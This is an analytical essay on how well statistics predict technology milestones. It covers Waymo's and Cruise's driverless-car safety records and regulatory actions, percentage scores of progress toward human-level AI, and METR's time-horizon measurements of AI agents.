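The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals were calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, which is reasonable because it is based on billions of miles of driving. The top row could still change a little because Waymo excludes a crash from it until a police report confirms how severe the injuries were.

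A fair human crash rate for comparison is hard to find. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

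Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, but a collision between a Waymo and someone else's car adds only one to Waymo's. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human drivers' crashes by the miles they drive would make them look almost twice as safe as they are in this comparison.

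The most debatable step is a correction for the 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo applies no such correction to the other two outcomes, which probably understates its advantage there.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts question how widely the result applies. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare. (Quartz overstates the match when it says the human drivers travelled identical routes. The baseline uses annual mileage for each area, so it can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.) None of the cities gets much snow. The human total also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

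Waymos often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this can't explain much of the drop in injuries. Airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

Insurance claims provide a second test, which partly accounts for fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises these results. Waymo was involved in the Swiss Re study, as it was in the crash comparison.

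Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes where they would have had 72. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types and so needs no mileage figures, is consistent with both results. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and many were presumably other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

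The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over 271 million miles at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo includes deaths in the top row of the table instead of reporting them separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. At most three of the crashes it counts can have been fatal, so its death rate could be well below the human rate or about equal to it.

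### What the crash rate predicted

Waymo's crash statistics come from a service already running, so they came too late to warn anyone before the first deployment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, the company's 2020 paper on Phoenix, reports that the 6.1 million miles driven earlier with safety drivers were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, but not in serious ones, which were too rare.

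Simulation could provide some evidence about serious crashes in advance. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this method tests the software only on crashes that people have, and a driverless car may fail in ways that people rarely do.

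Waymo's crash rates in its older cities would have roughly predicted its rates in newer ones. Its rate of injury crashes is 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the rates for its newer services in Austin and Atlanta are 0.52 and 0.81. Human drivers' rates in those four places differ more than threefold.

Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in a 2024 paper covering 7.1 million miles. The figure was 82% in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles, and it was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. It barely changed while Waymo grew from a handful of cities to 15. The safety advantage existed long before most of that growth, so something else must have determined when Waymo expanded.

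A running total also changes slowly when safety worsens. About a fifth of the miles date from the latest quarter, so if the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. The statistics cover only surface streets because Waymo still has too few freeway miles to compare, so they could not have included the failures that led to the ban.

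### Failures without a crash

A car can drive badly for a long time without hitting anyone. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. The following month some cars did it again, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that in November 2026 NHTSA began looking into whether the recall had worked. If no one is hit, each violation adds miles to Waymo's record without adding a crash.

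On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. In May the company recalled about 3,800 cars because they might enter flooded roads with higher speed limits, and later that month it suspended service in Atlanta over flooding. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) lists these events alongside earlier recalls over towed vehicles and poles.

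The harm driverless cars cause at emergency scenes is harder to measure, because it may fall on somebody who never comes near the car. If a driverless taxi stops in front of a fire engine, the crash statistics include the incident only if there is a collision. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called on companies to fix the problem, pointing out that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). California has since made a rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That threshold is lenient, because half an hour is a long time at a fire.

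The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links such failures to growth, because more cars in more cities keep meeting situations for which they have no script. Some of the increase comes simply from driving more miles. At 4 million miles a week, a situation that comes up once every 10 million miles occurs about 20 times a year. A fleet a tenth of the size would meet it about twice a year, and those cases might not be filmed. So a rise in reported glitches doesn't show that the cars are getting worse. The recurrences after a recall are more worrying, because the developer knew about the problem and believed it had a fix.

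### The freeway ban

Waymo had tested on California's freeways for years before it offered rides there in November 2025, according to Paoletto. From early April 2026, its cars in California and Arizona drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, changed the software, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

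In late October the service was still expanding, and Lambert reported that Waymo would add territory in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

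On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, though the public did not learn of the order until six days later. A DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department mentioned similar incidents on 18 May and found that the earlier corrections had not solved the problem. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order changed both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and for testing.

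Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". It also stopped freeway rides in other states, where California has no authority. Freeway rides had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on surface streets continued as usual.

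The pause was still nationwide on 19 November, when Weaver (2026) last updated *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*. To end the ban, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date. Meanwhile, Waymo has gone back to safety drivers on freeways, where it is testing with trained specialists at the wheel.

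The ban came one day short of a year after the public freeway rides began. In October 2026, a forecast that driverless cars would be carrying the public on California's freeways at the end of the year would have seemed likely to be right, given Waymo's years of freeway testing and excellent crash record. The recall was a better guide for anyone who then asked whether the same failure had come back, but only the company and the regulators could have tracked that closely between June and November.

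Nobody has enough freeway mileage yet to show whether Waymo's cars prevent injuries there as they do on surface streets. If they do, the ban may have been too strict, because moving those trips to human drivers could cause more harm than the incursions would have. But a dozen harmless incursions are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, and a road worker has no protection from a car at freeway speed.

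### Cruise in 2023

Cruise's service ended after a single crash, though there had been signs of trouble. California had let the company expand in stages. From June 2022 it could charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed paid rides throughout the city at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

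On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the expansion. It found the cars unsafe for public use and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted driverless operation everywhere, and never again carried the public without drivers.

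Pulling over after a crash is a sensible item for a component checklist, and the Cruise car could do it, but the car did not recognize that somebody was underneath. This is another example of Koopman's stop-sign problem.

The crash rate did give some warning. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared about a million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco with three quarters of a million driverless Cruise miles and found that Cruise's cars crashed more often. With safety drivers on board, test cars had crashed about as often as human drivers did, so supervised testing had hidden some of the difference that mattered. The paper came out in March 2024, five months after the suspension, but regulators already had most of the underlying reports in 2023.

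Permits and growth were poor predictors in Cruise's case. In the summer of 2023, the company operated in more cities, for longer hours and over a larger permitted area than ever. A forecaster who took each new permit as evidence of progress would have been most confident just before its service ended.

### The people behind driverless cars

When a driverless car can't interpret a scene, it can contact a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo says this assistance helps its cars in challenging or uncommon situations and is part of what allows the company to grow safely. An outside audit found that Waymo's programme follows the industry's best practices.

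Companies have disclosed little about how often this happens. The four stops per hundred rides that Hubbard found in California's latest data amount to one every 49 seconds across the state. Kyle Vogt of Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4% of the time, and Cruise said this happened once every four or five miles. He added that many of these requests resolved themselves before anyone looked, because the cars sent them early.

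Waymo's California figure of four stops per hundred rides can't be compared directly with Cruise's much higher figure for help, because it counts only stops, and a car may request help without stopping. Waymo also publishes no comparable series over time, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars need less help than they did two years ago.

Remote help can also fall behind when many cars need it at once, a weakness that an average rate does not show. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymos stopped at intersections. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a signal without power as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and so many requests came at once that the answers were late. Although the cars had the necessary skill and most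 performed well, the service still blocked streets.

A staff large enough to handle four requests for help per hundred rides would face 25 times as many if some event made every car request help once. Blackouts, floods and earthquakes do this because they affect a whole fleet at once. The formula for adding up failure rates assumes that failures are independent, and these are not. Driverless cars that need very little human help on an ordinary day may need a great deal during such an event.

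### Permits, limits and safety cases

Regulators and developers limit the area, speed, hours and weather at first, and try to relax those limits only as the evidence grows. This keeps early failures few and at low speed, though the evidence from each stage can be thin. California requires 50,000 miles of driving in each test phase. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver has an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The requirement can expose a car that fails every few thousand miles, but it can't distinguish a car twice as dangerous as a person from one twice as safe.

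Each operating limit also keeps companies from collecting the evidence they need for the next stage. Carrying passengers at night taught Cruise little about how its cars would handle daytime traffic, and 271 million miles on surface streets did not show how Waymo's cars would handle a closed freeway ramp. Insurers have a similar problem deciding how much an old record should count when the operational design domain changes.

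A safety case is meant to fill this gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo sorts hazards by type, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new software release against those criteria before cars running it carry anyone. Crash statistics, which come afterwards, test whether this process works, and on surface streets they suggest that it works well.

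A safety case therefore comes before deployment, but it can only cover hazards that the developer has thought of, or whose frequency it has estimated correctly. Waymo presumably did this work before it opened freeway rides in 2025 and again before it resumed them in 2026, but its cars entered construction zones both times. Forecasters also can't see the information they would need, because Waymo's public summary of the method gives neither the thresholds nor how close a given release came to them.

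Even with open data, the choice of measure affects how safe Waymo looks. In June 2025, the company refocused its safety page on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). This was reasonable, since 41% of its reported collisions change a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. But Waymo also looks best on severe outcomes. In the 7.1-million-mile study, injury crashes fell by 80% and police-reported crashes by only 55%. Waymo still provides data on the minor crashes as a download.

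NHTSA now wants a public test that driverless cars must pass. It plans to define "behavioral competencies" and ways to measure them, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether a vehicle complies. This would be a component checklist with legal force, and it could set a useful minimum, particularly if it covered how cars handle school buses and construction zones.

Such a list would reveal little about the distance still to go. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-part test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The first part checked 14 competencies, and the system had six, or 43%. In the tests it also crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At the 20-month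 halving time used earlier, closing that gap would take more than 16 years. The tests also found dangerous situations in which nobody had known the system would fail, and those were not among the 14 competencies.

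## Percentage scores for progress toward human-level AI

Researchers have also tried to measure the overall progress of AI as a percentage, where 100% is human-level AI, which many of them call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some asked experts what fraction of the distance their field had covered. Others tested a system's abilities one by one and added up the results.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

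The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simple way to turn such a fraction into a date. If a field has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance in $t$ years, and continues at the same average speed, the time left is

$$T = t\,\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

In 2012 Hanson guessed that the parts of AI he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. At the same rate, the rest would take another 180 years if the figure was 10%, or 380 if it was 5%. Hanson concluded only that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

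AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the formula to two surveys. In the first, Hanson informally asked roughly 15 experts, all with at least 20 years in their subfields, how far those subfields had come. In the second, from 2016, machine-learning researchers considered where their area was when they started and where it would be when software had roughly human-level ability at its tasks, then estimated how much of that distance had already been covered.

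| Group | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years | 2052 |
| Narrower subfields | 70 | 44 years | 2064 |

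(The last two groups add up to more than 107, so some people presumably count in both.)

Hanson's median of 372 years is exactly what the formula gives for an answer of 5% in 2012, after subtracting the eight years to 2020. When the percentage is this small, a slight change in it greatly changes the estimate. An answer of 6% would have shortened the estimate by 67 years, and nobody can judge a research field's progress to the nearest percentage point.

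### Why the answers differ tenfold

Experience accounts for part of the gap between the surveys. In the 2016 data, an answer of about 15% would produce the group's median wait for both a newcomer with five years in the field and a veteran with 25. The formula gives the veteran a wait five times as long because the same fraction took five times as many years. AI Impacts considers it possible that most of the progress had come in the last five years, or that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. People may also tend to choose a modest-sounding fraction regardless of how long they have been in the field.

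The assumption of constant speed matters even more. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles every $d$ years, and did so throughout the period the expert is looking back on. The wait then becomes

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1-f}{f}\left(1 - 2^{-t/d}\right)\right).$$

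Suppose an expert estimated in 2012 that the field had covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in the previous 20 years. At a constant pace, the remaining 95% would take 380 years, until 2392. It would take 39 years, until 2051, if the pace doubled every ten years, and 21 years, until 2033, if it doubled every five. The same estimate is compatible with all three dates because a percentage doesn't measure how quickly the pace is changing.

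The choice of subfields also affects the date. Hanson's experts worked in areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which were absent from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but about half of the subfields would still be below that level. If every subfield is necessary, the slowest one determines the date, just as the worst skill determined the failure rate of the hypothetical car. The answers for machine learning as a whole imply human level 12 years sooner than the answers for narrower subfields, which is odd because the whole field can hardly get there before its parts.

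Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated directly when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 2056, the same year the formula gave. The match is only weak confirmation, because both figures come from the same people and other ways of asking for the date gave less consistent answers.

By late 2026 the longest of these waits looked far too long. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI was already superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and as good as experts at coding tasks lasting several hours. Natural language processing was one of the subfields in Hanson's survey, so at least one subfield got most of the way to human level centuries before the median date. Robotic grasping, also in the survey, is still well below human level. The 2016 survey's date of 2056 can't be scored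 yet, but it also looks too late for work with text. Todd later scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had been too slow.

### Ten domains and a total

A score based on tests of the systems themselves doesn't rely on anyone's sense of how close they are to human-level AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and 100 points means AGI.

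| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
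| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Many of the tests are easy for people. One memory storage test requires the system to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and one speed test requires it to draw circles with a mouse. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it did not keep learning after training. Users could work around this by giving it whole documents each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

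They also warn that the total "could be misleading". A system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They weight the ten scores equally but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Nobody seems to have published a score on this scale for a 2026 model. In August the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), takes its scores from their original table. Anyone can grade a model by hand, but graders may reach different totals. Todd expected GPT-5.4, running as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

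### Penalising an uneven profile

An ordinary average lets ten points for mathematics make up for none for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages that tolerate less and less of this. Write $s_i$ for the score in domain $i$, as a fraction of human level. The average with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

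When $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single score near zero lowers the result sharply. When $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. The coherence score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

| Model | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Coherence score |
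|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point more than the table by Hendrycks and colleagues.)

This measure handles the amnesia example better. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage would score 38% by Fourati's formula, compared with an ordinary average of 90%. But the formula can't use a true zero, because the harsher averages would all fall to zero, so Fourati replaces zero with a millionth of human level. That number is arbitrary, but it affects the scores. If a zero counted as 1% of human level instead, GPT-5 would score about 36%.

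Fourati regards even 24% as an upper bound, because the domain scores are averages that hide failures. For example, GPT-5 gets six of the ten points for hearing, all for recognising speech and producing a natural voice, and none for rhythm, musical judgment or hearing the separate sounds in words. A geometric mean within that domain would reduce its 60% almost to zero. Using geometric means within domains can therefore give nearly any system a very low score, and it isn't obvious that an AI needs a sense of rhythm to be generally intelligent.

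As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. The resemblance was probably a coincidence, because the puzzles don't test whether a system remembers last week's conversation. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on them, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, but without memory storage its coherence score could not exceed 38%.

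Fourati also applied the method to 17 well-known benchmarks and got 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. This figure and the earlier 24% come from different sets of tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much AI improved in those few months. Fourati thinks a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability has not achieved "a given fraction of AGI" at all.

### Extending the scores to a date

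Neither paper extrapolates its scores to a date for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Extending a straight line through the scores is still a useful test of whether such percentages could predict a date, but the resulting dates are not forecasts.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. The ordinary average rose by 30 points in that time, leaving 43 to go. At the same pace, it would reach 100% in another 42 months, in early 2029. The coherence score rose by 17 points, leaving 76 to go, so it would take another 130 months and reach 100% in mid-2036. The two dates are more than seven years apart, although both projections use the same models and test results.

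Counting a zero as 1% of human level would bring the coherence date forward to about the start of 2032. A small improvement in the weakest domain would change it even more. Fourati considers a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%. With that model in place of GPT-5, the coherence line would reach 100% around the beginning of 2028 and the ordinary average in mid-2028, even though coherence is the stricter measure.

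If each domain is extended separately at its pace over those 29 months, reasoning would have reached full marks in August 2026, vision would reach them in 2029, and working memory in late 2032. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed would never reach full marks, because GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 in those domains, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. The total score reaches 100% in 2029 only if these three domains start to improve and others keep gaining points after reaching full marks.

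### A countdown at 98%

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, by the AI consultant Alan Thompson (2026), uses a different list and gives a much higher score. Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of a median human, including in the physical world, and raises a single percentage when a new result seems to justify it. The countdown was at 48% for GPT-4 and at 95% in October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues published a score of 57% for GPT-5. Thompson objects that a well-educated adult, the standard they use, is too high a bar, that psychologists dispute the theory behind their ten domains, and that an intelligence without a body isn't general.

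| Date | Countdown | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64% | 36 |
| End of 2024 | 88% | 12 |
| July 2025 | 94% | 6 |
| November 2025 | 96% | 4 |
| July 2026 | 98% | 2 |

The countdown rose four points in the last year and would reach 100% in January 2027 if it continued at that rate. But the number of points left fell by two thirds in 2024 and by another two thirds by November 2025. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, the countdown will never reach 100%. The scale gives no reason to prefer either projection, because Thompson never defined a point as a fixed amount of time, effort or ability.

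In 2023, readers extrapolated the countdown with curves that reached 100% in January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 and October 2026. Thompson's update of 31 July 2026 still had it at 98%, so the first three predictions were wrong.

One of the unfinished items is assembling IKEA furniture. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it screwed a bulb in on only 36% of attempts and sealed a ziplock bag on 40%. Thompson added a point for the system but noted that it was still less reliable than a typical person. Like the driving checklists, the countdown doesn't specify a required success rate or a pace of improvement.

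The percentage can pass a milestone before the problem behind it is solved. Thompson originally described the 50% mark as a stage at which models are helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness, and the countdown reached it in June 2023. Two years later GPT-5 still gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a difficult test of factual recall. The percentage can also stay the same when AI gains a new ability. Todd had listed flying a drone among the things AI couldn't do. Only months later, in July 2026, Thompson recorded that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had beaten the results of human–AI teams on four of five drone-flying tasks, but he didn't raise the percentage.

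### What the scores are good for

A list of abilities can still be useful. "AGI" was so vague that two people could disagree about its date for years without noticing that they meant different things. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that a detailed definition at least lets them disagree about the same thing. (Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition.) Tesla could rename an item on its own feature list, but the ten-domain test fixes its structure in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions, gives the test credit for this because it prevents a system from passing by doing well on a favourable selection.

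The separate scores also show which abilities could hold up progress. Khoja and Hiscott sort the missing points by the kind of advance each one needs: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as large as the design behind all current language models. They put nearly everything in the first group. On one set of spatial-reasoning tests, for example, the best score they cite rose from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%. They think only memory storage needs a breakthrough.

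From this Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident. Later events can contradict this forecast, unlike the scores. A model can't reach 95% without at least half the points for memory storage, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from the breakthrough needed there. The straight line through the total score reaches 95% in September 2028, close to Khoja's 50% date, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the breakthrough comes late.

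Newer lists may cover more abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another taxonomy of human abilities and a way to test AI systems on them, partly because it is still unclear how far AI is from matching people. Todd suspects that even full marks on the ten domains wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test.

Autonomy may be one of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that the ten-domain score leaves out autonomous agency, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. Planning is worth one point out of 100, which GPT-5 already has for problems such as fitting three European cities into a 14-day trip. But in spring 2026, Todd still ranked AI below almost everyone at managing tasks that take more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate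 a bathroom.

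## Tests of AI agents: task length and consistency

An AI agent that works on something for days has to keep track of what it is doing and recover from its own mistakes, which ten separate ability scores can easily miss. METR's time horizon, the length of task (for a person) that an agent completes half the time, gets at this more directly. (It isn't the length of time an agent can run by itself. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.)

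### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Another seven were research-engineering problems of eight hours each, and 66 were single steps lasting 30 seconds at most, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task was to write a script that converts data from one format to another.

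Contractors were timed doing most of the longer tasks, and METR's own staff were timed doing the shortest. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Together, the contractors and staff made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

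Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the results as success or failure. Success became rarer as tasks got longer: the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}.$$

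When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR puts the average slope at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

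In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249), though growth may have been faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend since 2019 and expected horizons to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

### From an hour to a working week

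METR's January 2026 revision of the tests, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows how the 50% horizons of five models changed. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | First tests | Revised tests | 95% interval |
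|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

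The trend also depends partly on which tasks are used. Older models did worse on METR's revised set and newer ones did better, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The estimates are least reliable for the longest time horizons. People had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR estimated the length of the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also reports that results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as fewer tasks remain that agents can't do. Fixing one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by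 up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

By then agents were solving many of the hardest tasks. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

In November 2026 METR released a harder set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling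 about every 3.6 months. The new tests include far longer tasks than the old ones, but the task lengths are still estimates.

Those two figures fit the earlier ones well. The horizon grew from 59 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, which is 5.4 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.7 months. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to only about seven hours. At the newer pace, the horizon would reach one month around the middle of 2027, at least a year before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues gave.

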